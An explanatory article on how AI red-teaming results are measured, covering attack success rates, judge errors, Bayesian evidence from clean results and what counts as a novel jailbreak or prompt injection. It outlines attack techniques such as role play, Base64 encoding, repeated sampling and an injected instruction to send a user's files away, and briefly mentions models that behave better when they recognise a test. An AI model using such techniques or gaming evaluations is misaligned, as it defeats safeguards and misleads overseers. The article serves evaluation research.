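# Measuring novelty in AI red teaming: new vulnerabilities versus known attack techniques

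## What red teaming produces and the two questions it can answer

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find behaviour its developer does not want. Developers attack their own models before release and invite outside experts to do the same, and other AI models now do much of the work. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union against a "blue team" that represented the United States. The idea later spread to computer security.

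A red teaming exercise produces a record of each attempt, and a common summary of these records is the percentage of attempts that worked. A developer would also want to know whether the attackers reused a trick that had circulated online for two years or found a weakness that no one had written down, but nobody can tell that from the percentage alone.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of a model it trained to attack other models, concentrates on two kinds of attack. The first is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. The attacker is the user, who might ask for advice the model should refuse, then reword the request or present it as fictional role play until the model complies.

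A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material a model reads, that makes the model act against its user or operator. For example, a web page that an assistant is summarising might contain a line telling it to send the user's files elsewhere. The attacker is now a third party, and the user is the likely victim. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the problem to the fact that generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so whoever controls a document can try to pass off part of it as a command. The taxonomy calls this the indirect form, to distinguish it from the direct form, in which the user types text meant to override the application designer's instructions.

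A technique is the reusable idea in an attack, such as role play or encoding (putting the request into a cipher or some other notation). A failure mode is the weakness in the system that one or more techniques exploit. Vassilev and colleagues group manual jailbreaks under two failure modes. In one, the model's tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training, which role play exploits. In the other, the model can interpret kinds of input that its safety training never covered, so encoding the request or translating it into a less common language can work. Because several techniques may share a single failure mode, the number of techniques can differ considerably from the number of failure modes.

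### One attempt, from goal to log entry

Suppose a red teamer wants to know whether a chatbot will write a phishing email in a bank's name. That is the attack goal, which usually comes from the instructions for the exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found goals ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories.

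The red teamer picks a technique, such as role play, and writes the exact input. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as a transformation of a plain harmful request *P* into a disguised prompt *P′*. The chatbot's response depends on the prompt, the operator's standing instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Because of this randomness, the same input may fail once and succeed on the next try.

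A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) lists the usual options as keyword search, a trained text classifier, a language model, or a human reader. The choice matters when the response is neither a refusal nor a useful answer. If the chatbot writes an email so vague that no one would fall for it, a rule that only looks for phrases of refusal will record a success, but a human reader may not. In its jailbreak benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons sends its evaluator model the original request along with the response, which seems sensible because a role-play frame can obscure what the attacker was after.

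Last, a person or a tool records the attempt. *garak* (2024) describes an open-source tool that automates the whole process, with "probes" that send prompts, "detectors" that analyse the responses and a "hitlog" that documents the activity. For human testers, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the common elements of a log entry as the prompt and output, the category of the finding, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The list does not include whether anyone had seen the attack before.

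The exact input and the response to it make up one attack instance. The attack success rate (ASR) adds up the verdicts on many of them. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, give the classical formula:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} I(Q_i)$$

Here *D* is the set of test queries, |*D*| is the number of queries in it, and *I*(*Qᵢ*) equals 1 if the model complied with query *Qᵢ* and 0 if it did not. Some teams count attempts, while others count goals. Wallace and colleagues, for example, report the percentage of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. If a team tries each of 100 goals ten times and succeeds exactly once on 60 of them, its ASR is 6 percent by attempts and 60 percent by goals. This difference is one of several reasons why comparing published rates is risky.

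### Known-attack testing and discovery

With these records, a red-teaming exercise can address either of two questions: whether the system is still vulnerable to known attacks, or whether it has weaknesses that nobody has recorded.

Known-attack testing works like regression testing in software, where programmers keep a test for each bug they have fixed and rerun all the tests whenever the code changes, in case an old bug has come back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends doing the same for AI agents by turning every discovered attack into an automated test and releasing no version that fails the suite. Because the set of attacks is fixed, results can be compared across versions, and testing ends once every attack has been run.

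The set also becomes outdated. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a conference presentation, depicts a benchmark whose list of attacks was fixed at release while new papers and code kept appearing. A model could resist every attack on such a list and still be vulnerable to one published the following month. GPT-4 had a similar problem. Purpura and colleagues note that it was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training data, which its safety training had not included. A regression suite of English prompts would have missed these attacks.

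The search for new vulnerabilities has no natural stopping point. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed as an open question whether red teams could detect most serious vulnerabilities or whether the attack surface was too broad. This search also calls for a different set-up. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI often gives exploratory testers open-ended instructions and lets them choose what to test, while more structured tests may specify domains and attackers in advance. But this freedom doesn't guarantee that testers will explore widely. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that some testers under time limits kept returning to one risk area because harmful output was easy to produce there.

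Ahmad and colleagues make a similar but slightly different distinction when they list "discovery of novel risks" and "stress testing mitigations" as separate goals. Their distinction depends on the purpose of the exercise, while the two questions here differ in whether the attack was already on record. Their example of stress testing is a category of "visual synonyms" (roughly, innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden one) that got past the filters on sexual content in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. If no one had documented that category before, the testers made a discovery while stress-testing a defence.

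Discovery supplies the attacks that known-attack tests reuse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a procedure in which testers first search for inputs that break the system's rules, then sort the successful ones and turn some into repeatable test cases. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts from ones that red teamers had written. A few researchers report on discovery itself. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time and scores each by how much it differs from the starting prompts, public benchmarks and known families of attack.

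### Two exercises compared

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Exercise A makes 1,000 attempts on a chatbot. Of these, 600 succeed, all with one technique that has been in print for a year. Exercise B makes 1,000 attempts on another company's chatbot, and 20 succeed. When B's team sorts the 20 by the weakness behind them, it finds four failure modes. Three of the four are missing from its reference library, the dated collection of known attacks against which it compares its findings. (At what level a finding should count as new is a separate problem; the example settles it by counting failure modes.)

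By success rate A is far ahead, 60 percent to 2. By undocumented failure modes it is 0 to 3.

A's developer has learned that a public technique works on its product more often than not. That is urgent, because anyone who can find the technique can use it, and real attackers tend not to be inventive. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. The developer can also measure whether a change to the model helps by rerunning the same 1,000 attempts and seeing whether the number of successes falls from 600 to 300 or to 3. But the exercise added nothing to the library, and the developer learned very little about weaknesses from the six-hundredth success that it had not learned from the fiftieth. It also doesn't know what other techniques would work, because the success rate would be 60 percent whether the red team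 tried others and failed or never tried any.

B's developer has three weaknesses to investigate that its existing tests would probably not have caught, but it knows much less about how serious they are. The twenty successes across four failure modes could be split 17, 1, 1 and 1. A failure mode with a single success might be a fluke of the model's randomness, or it might work nine times in ten once an attacker understands it. B's team has to repeat those inputs and vary them to find out which. The 2 percent figure is not very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one weakness and B found three that its developer did not know about.

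So A's developer has a repair to make and a way to check it, while B's developer has something new to understand. Once B's team has documented its three failure modes, they become part of the regression suite. A later exercise that succeeds through one of them is a rediscovery. The developer will then want to know how often this happens, which is the kind of figure exercise A produced.

### From written findings to percentages

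Reporting a percentage is a fairly recent practice. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* said that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems had "only just begun". The AI developer Anthropic started red-teaming research in mid-2022. Its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) says that it found a large literature on attacking software at the time, but few standards for attacking language models. It hired crowdworkers and asked them to decide for themselves what to attack.

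The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues covers six exercises from that early period, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude models. It found no standard for reporting. Only half of the exercises led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and the organisers of only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

Automation made red-teaming results easy to count. Anthropic, as a developer, describes a progression in which experts first define a threat and probe the model ad hoc, then gradually standardise the inputs that work, and finally use a language model to produce hundreds or thousands of variations. Nobody reads every transcript at that scale, so a rate is the obvious summary. Chouldechova and colleagues (January 2026) observe that red teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about vulnerabilities and effective attacks, but that practitioners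 now increasingly use it to obtain numbers, often success rates. Policy documents use these numbers too. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites falling success rates for prompt injection as evidence that training against attacks improved during 2025.

The literature grew quickly over the same period. Lin and colleagues counted papers on red teaming generative models, including defences and benchmarks as well as attacks. They found 2 papers in January 2023, 46 in November 2023 and 57 in February 2024. The total for the first three months of the year rose from 8 in 2023 to 122 in 2024. Their survey stops in March 2024, so it is now out of date. In a talk on the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev gave a figure of more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, though that field also includes attacks on image classifiers. *Jailbreak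 Foundry* reports about 50,000 papers on language-model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. These totals measure different things and can't be added together, but anyone who claims a new attack has a great deal of earlier work to check it against.

By November 2026, most of the published work used automated methods. Of the 228 items in the review of instructions by Feffer and colleagues, 190 were automated and 38 were manual. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, and they say its purpose is to discover novel prompt injections. Their headline comparison with human red teamers still counts only the scenarios in which an attack worked.

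## What a success rate or a clean result shows

In the invented comparison, exercise A succeeded on 60 percent of its 1,000 attempts. Its developer cares about that number only if it also holds for other attacks, such as those that customers and criminals will try next month. Chouldechova and colleagues base their argument on this gap between the attempts made and the claim someone wants to support. They conclude that many published comparisons of success rates use numbers that measure different things.

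### What the rate estimates

They use the clinical trial as their model. Suppose 65 percent of the trial patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. These rates describe the patients in the trial, and they serve as estimates to support the broader claim that the new treatment is better for patients in general. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

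An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. In the simplest case, with one try per request, it estimates

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P);P) = 1\right]$$

Here *P* is a harmful request drawn from a distribution of goals 𝒟, *L*(*P*) is the model's response, and *s* equals 1 if the response really meets the criteria for success. Three choices therefore determine the quantity: the success criteria, the distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. Two ASRs are worth comparing if they have what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and also measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are alike enough for a difference between them to support the claim. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its own quantity accurately.

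A larger sample helps with neither, but it does reduce sampling noise, which can be substantial. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 58 percent, and many jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 requests.

Poorly chosen test requests can make jailbreak success rates misleading. In a large 2024 comparison of jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of the big AI companies, including "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above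 80 percent in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those rates are poor evidence that the models were unsafe, because answering a permitted question is not a failure. Comparing rates between categories has a similar flaw, since no one has checked that the requests about crime are as hard to get answered as the requests about adult content.

### Repeated tries

If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

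$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, even though the technique stays the same.

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues compares two attacks that got different numbers of tries. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request alone and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89 percent against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported 31 percent for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response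 per request. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would credit GCG with a success if any of 392 strings from its search had worked.

They also reran the experiment to find out how much the settings themselves mattered. Using the same 100 requests, from a dataset called MaliciousInstruct, they collected 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model the one-try success rate stayed near 20 percent at almost every setting, rising only at the highest temperatures. The rate for at least one success in 49 tries, however, climbed as the temperature went up. (On the smaller 7B model the one-try rate rose more noticeably too.)

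A model's one-try success rate can stay flat while its success rate over many tries climbs. For example, two hypothetical models could both have a one-try rate of 20 percent. The first always answers the same 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, so its rate after 49 tries is still 20 percent. The second has a 20 percent chance of answering each of the 100 requests on each try, so its rate after 49 tries is almost 100 percent. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 part of the way from the first pattern towards the second. The chance of success fell for many requests, but fewer requests had a chance of almost zero. The *p* in the formula must therefore be the success rate for a single request, not an average across requests.

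Simply repeating a request can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods Chu and colleagues tested reached 88 percent on that model with about 50 tries, and many others stayed below 60 percent. The two teams used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Text sampled at such a high temperature also tends to be garbled, so I expect some of the 83 percent to be judge error.

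Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Llama 2 7B Chat answered none of their 50 harmful requests when they asked each one once. When they asked each one 100 times, it answered half of them according to their strictest judge, and 42 percent according to one author's informal reading. Repeating the requests therefore raised the success rate from zero to over 40 percent without any attack technique.

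A best-of-100 success rate is useful because an attacker can also try 100 times, but it can mislead when it appears beside a one-try rate, for instance on a leaderboard. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. Against the model Vicuna-7B, rewording succeeded on 64 percent of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32 percent with one. When each attack had at most five responses per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66 percent and rewording on 16 percent. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because they also cut the number of separate rewording searches from five to one. Anyone who presents a new attack with a best-of-*K* rate should therefore also report the success rate of *K* tries without the attack.

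### Errors by the judge

The criteria *s* in the definition are an ideal. In practice, researchers use a judge instead, and they have never agreed on which one. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that lists of refusal phrases, the crudest method, made up 23.1 percent of the judges used.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first under keyword matching, with a 96.0 percent ASR, but last, with 2.7 percent, when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no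 refusal phrase, even though they don't help with the request.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 responses that human annotators had already labelled. Gao's error figures imply that the annotators rated about 45 percent of the responses harmful, a classifier trained for the task about 53 percent, and the weakest of three small general-purpose language models about 3 percent.

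If a judge's error rates are known, the distortion is easy to calculate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on an attack method, reports that its own judge had a false positive rate of 9.6 percent and a true positive rate of 85.2 percent on 279 human-labelled responses. With that judge, a true attack success rate of 10 percent would appear as about 17 percent, and a true rate of 90 percent as about 78 percent.

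The distortion matters more because it can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rate is 46 percent for the system where the judge misses more successes and 60 percent for the one where it raises more false alarms. Beyer and colleagues found similar differences in practice when they ran two popular judges on more than five million responses. The gap between the success rates measured by the two judges varied with the attack and the model, and reached 25 percentage points for some attacks.

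Studies disagree about how good the best judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best one breaks each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answers separately. It agreed with people 92.3 percent of the time on one set and 95.2 percent on the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses and found that four judges did little better than chance.

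All three studies tested the HarmBench classifier, and its results help to explain why they conflict. It was right 90 percent of the time in Gao's test and 88 percent on one of Mu's sets, but Schwinn and colleagues report figures as low as 45 percent. They labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to classify and left the doubtful cases. Their result probably understates how accurate judges are in general.

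False positives matter more for attacks that make many tries, because one flagged response is enough to count the attack as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5.8 percent of failures, the rate for Mu's best judge on one set. If its errors were independent, 50 failed responses to one request would produce at least one false success 95 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a flat refusal will rarely fool a good judge, so the true figure should be lower. But Schwinn and colleagues did see the effect on one small model. Best-of-N, which samples many slightly altered requests, had the highest reported ASR of the attacks they compared, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives.

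Even a single judge may be inconsistent. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, which lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. The size of the effect is uncertain because they used only ten prompts, and requiring ten unanimous verdicts will also exclude some real successes.

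A higher ASR for a new attack may thus come from extra tries, easier requests or a lenient judge. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their criticism when it is used only to show that a failure is possible, because one verified harmful response is enough to show this, without a success rate. When a red team finds nothing, no single response can show that a failure is impossible.

### The evidence in a clean result

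Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result, meaning one with no successful attacks, should change anyone's mind. She sets up two hypotheses: the model is unsafe (*H*₁), or its risk is acceptable (*H*₀). Two probabilities describe the test:

- *q*₁ is the chance that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model.
- *q*₀ is the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one.

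A clean result has probability 1 − *q*₁ if the model is unsafe and 1 − *q*₀ if it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by the ratio of the two. After *n* independent clean runs the factor is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Taking the logarithm to base 2 turns this into bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The runs then add up to *nκ* bits, with

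$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

Kaur works through several cases. She chose the rates to show how the measure behaves, and they do not describe any real procedure.

| Procedure | Runs | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Evidence in a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that separates the two kinds of model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits |
| Campaign that breaks both equally often | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
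| Campaign that barely separates them | 5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2.92 bits |
| Fixed benchmark | 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 bits |

In the first case, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would now be 90 percent confident that it is acceptable. In the second case, a clean result is equally likely whether the model is unsafe or acceptable, so it is not evidence for either. The attack succeeds against unsafe models 90 percent of the time in both cases, so a reader given only this success rate could not tell the two cases apart.

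The benchmark is the same size as AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At these low rates, a clean result would raise the same person's estimate only from 50 to 56 percent. Roughly 4,400 prompts would be needed to provide as much evidence as one run of the first campaign.

Judge errors weaken the evidence further, because false alarms raise *q*₀ and missed successes lower *q*₁. If the judge in *ATTCK-R* scored the first campaign, 0.9 and 0.1 would become about 0.78 and 0.17, and the evidence would fall from 3.17 bits to 1.89.

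### Where clean results are strong

Clean results can still be informative, and Kaur wrote her paper partly to counter the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. The benchmarks work well where harms are common. Suppose an unsafe model produces harm on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent. The unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so it would be unlikely to pass them all. A clean result would provide 3.78 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, enough to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of almost 14.

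More prompts are needed as the harm gets rarer. If an acceptable model always has half the harm rate of an unsafe one, cutting the odds that a model is unsafe tenfold takes 458 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1 percent, 4,602 when it is 0.1 percent and 46,049 when it is 0.01 percent. Kaur concludes that developers need another kind of evidence for rare and catastrophic harms. Even for these harms, a clean result sets an upper limit on the rate. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

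Kaur also argues that where harms are common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At the 1 percent rate, a clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence and a single failure 2.77. But at that rate both results point towards safety, because one failure in 520 is fewer than either kind of model would produce on average. The harm rate has to be between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent for a single failure to be evidence of danger but weaker evidence than a clean result is of safety. Whatever the rate, a reproducible failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean prompts can rule out.

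### Independent trials and known rates

Kaur's formula multiplies the evidence by *n*, so it matters a great deal what counts as a trial. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse its siblings. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it is clear that correlation within families reduces the effective sample size.

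When an expert adapts each attack to the last response, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework by counting each prompt as a trial.

Published figures don't always make clear what counted as a trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt from the report, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

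The assumption of known rates is harder to satisfy. To measure *q*₁, a red team has to run its whole procedure against a reference model known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring *q*₀ requires a model known to be acceptable, which is hard to obtain when the purpose of the test is to find out whether a model is acceptable. If the team can only put an upper limit on *q*₀, it can still calculate the minimum evidence that a clean result provides.

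Both rates can also be wrong for the model under test. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it will produce clean results even if it is unsafe, so the *q*₁ measured on the reference model will be too high for that model. Something similar happens without deception when the developer has trained the model on the attacks in the test.

### When the attacks are already public

Here is an invented case that applies Kaur's formula to known attacks. A red team has a suite of public jailbreaks that succeeds against unsafe models with probability 0.9 and against acceptable ones with probability 0.1. A clean run is worth 3.17 bits. Developers then train their models on these jailbreaks. The suite now succeeds against unsafe models only 12 percent of the time, while *q*₀ stays at 0.1. The evidence in a clean run becomes

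$$\left|\log_2\frac{1-0.12}{1-0.1}\right| \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

After a clean run, someone who started at even odds would now be 50.6 percent confident that the model is acceptable, whereas the same result used to justify 90 percent confidence. The team would need about 98 independent clean runs to get evidence as strong as one run originally gave, and rerunning a fixed list of prompts doesn't provide independent runs.

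The training may have done some good. The models do resist the public jailbreaks, and the suite still works as a regression test, but it can no longer identify models that have other weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues describe a real example. R2D2's developers trained the model against GCG, and it was fairly resistant to other attacks that push a model towards the same opening words. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt.

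To make clean results informative again, the red team needs attacks that still work on unsafe models, and these will often be attacks the developers have not trained on. But novelty alone isn't enough, because a new attack that breaks unsafe and acceptable models equally often still has a *κ* of zero.

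## What counts as a new finding

Before a red team can look for attacks that a developer hasn't trained its model against, it has to decide when two attacks are the same. Suppose a developer trained its chatbot to refuse a role play in which a retired bank clerk dictates a phishing email. A tester changes the clerk to a retired hacker, and the chatbot writes the email. The new prompt relies on the same idea as the old one, so it is a new finding only if the red team counts prompts rather than the ideas behind them.

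### Levels of novelty

A finding can be new at any of five levels:

- The wording is the exact text of the attack. Changing one word makes it new.
- The template is reusable text with a gap for the request, such as the bank clerk's story with room for any email.
- The technique here is role play.
- The failure mode here is the conflict between following instructions and safety training.
- The harm is what the attacker ends up with, such as a phishing email good enough to send.

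Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, list 28 jailbreaks that they tried on Anthropic's Claude models. One, from a 2023 paper, encodes the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Another came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. It also uses Base64, but presents the task as a puzzle from a hacking competition. The second jailbreak has a new template, but it uses the same technique, encoding, and exploits the same failure mode, since both rely on a kind of input that safety training didn't cover.

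The same sorting works for the whole list. Eight of the 28 jailbreaks were already public, and the other 20 came from bounty hunters or partner red teams. Zhu and colleagues label each jailbreak with one or more of six mechanisms, such as encoding or persona manipulation. If the eight public jailbreaks are the reference library, the other 20 are all new as templates. Thirteen of them have a combination of labels that none of the eight has. Only one has a label that doesn't appear among the eight. It sets up a pattern with a long run of examples, a technique that other researchers published in 2024. If the library also includes that publication, none of the 20 uses a new mechanism.

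Six labels are very coarse, though. The prompt injection label covers both forged conversation markers and an invented government exercise, which a finer list would probably separate.

A known attack can cause a new harm when it is used on a more capable model. Zhu and colleagues used harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones to measure how much accuracy models lose when they answer through a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as it could, lost 7.7 percent. This is partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot. An old cipher that produced garbled answers from one model may produce useful ones from its successor, which gives the developer a new problem.

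### New to whom

Whether a finding is new also depends on whose records it is checked against. Anthropic, for example, had the full templates of the 20 jailbreaks from bounty hunters and partners, but Zhu and colleagues published only a line or so about each and withheld the rest. If a stranger rebuilt one of those templates today, it would be new to the public record even though Anthropic already had it.

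The right record to check a finding against depends on the decision. A developer choosing what to repair should compare the finding with its own files. Someone estimating whether criminals already have the attack should look at what is public. The tester's prior knowledge matters mainly for judging the tester.

Novelty is harder to judge when an AI model generates the attacks, because its training data may include descriptions of them. A prompt that is missing from the red team's library may still be close to a blog post in that data, which the red team can rarely search. Publication dates provide the clearest evidence. If a model without web access produces a technique first published after its training data ends, it can't have copied the publication.

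### Copying, rediscovery and recombination

A finding that matches an attack in the library is a rediscovery, but the match doesn't show whether the tester copied the attack or thought of it independently. Neither adds anything to the library. An independent rediscovery does suggest, as copying does not, that the weakness is easy to find, in which case attackers will probably find it too.

The texts alone rarely show which of the two happened. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections to build a test for software that detects malicious "skills". A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an AI agent can do. Eleven of the collections supplied 8,414 malicious records. Removing exact copies left 7,562, and ignoring formatting differences such as trailing spaces left 7,539. The most duplicated skill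 appeared 54 times.

Wang and colleagues then looked for skills built from the same template. They replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders and grouped the skills whose remaining text was similar enough. This produced 4,588 families, of which 3,219 had a single member. To check the groups, they showed 72 pairs from within families to a language model, which judged that every pair shared a template. This check could detect families that were too broad, but not related skills that the method had failed to group.

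Roughly, 7,539 is a count of wordings and 4,588 a count of templates. Wang and colleagues warn that neither is a count of independent attacks. Two skills in one family may share little more than boilerplate, and a thorough paraphrase of an attack may be placed in a different family from the original. They record a skill as derived from another only where the source collection documents it. By that standard, they could mark only 165 of the 8,414 records as independent, and the status of 4,180 is unknown.

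Two of the collections have no identical skills, even ignoring formatting, but 26 families contain skills from both. Those families cover 42 percent of one collection and 63 percent of the other. One team may have copied from the other, both may have started from the same material, or they may have converged on similar layouts. Wang and colleagues decline to choose among these explanations. Doing so would take evidence of how the teams worked, such as drafts, dates or a log of what each team had read.

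Recombination, which joins or adjusts known techniques, falls between copying and invention. It is common. Of the 28 jailbreaks listed by Zhu and colleagues, 17 have more than one mechanism label, and automated AI attackers have many published techniques to combine. A recombination has a new template but no new technique. Developers still need to know about it if it works where the separate parts fail. It is hard to tell from the prompt whether a recombination exposes a new failure mode. Software testers had the same difficulty with crashes and resolved it by looking at the repair.

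### Crashes, bugs and the same-fix test

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated or altered inputs and seeing which ones make it crash. A single mistake in the code can cause thousands of crashes, so counting crashes is a poor way to count bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) tells bugs apart by their fixes. If two inputs crash a program and one fix stops both crashes, the inputs identify the same bug. The fix has to be "minimal", because a patch that repaired several mistakes at once would make them look like one.

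Klees and colleagues applied the test to *cxxfilt*, a small tool that turns compiler-generated names back into readable ones. Two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, had found 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version. The researchers built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change to the code, and ran every input on every version to see which change stopped the crash. They added tools that detect memory errors, so that a bug would still count if it no longer caused a visible crash. They also read each change that stopped a crash, and split one large update into five separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

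Testers usually rely on shortcuts to count bugs. AFL treats a crash as unique if the program took a sufficiently different path through its code, which gave 57,044 unique crashes, more than 6,300 for every real bug. A second shortcut, which compares the last few function calls before the crash, gave 595 groups, about 66 for every real bug. About 16 percent of those groups also mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug, which only two inputs triggered, had no group of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

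The shortcuts can also mislead anyone comparing two tools. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but its lead in real bugs was small and not statistically significant. Every run found the same three bugs, and more than 10,000 inputs could trigger each one. No run found all nine bugs.

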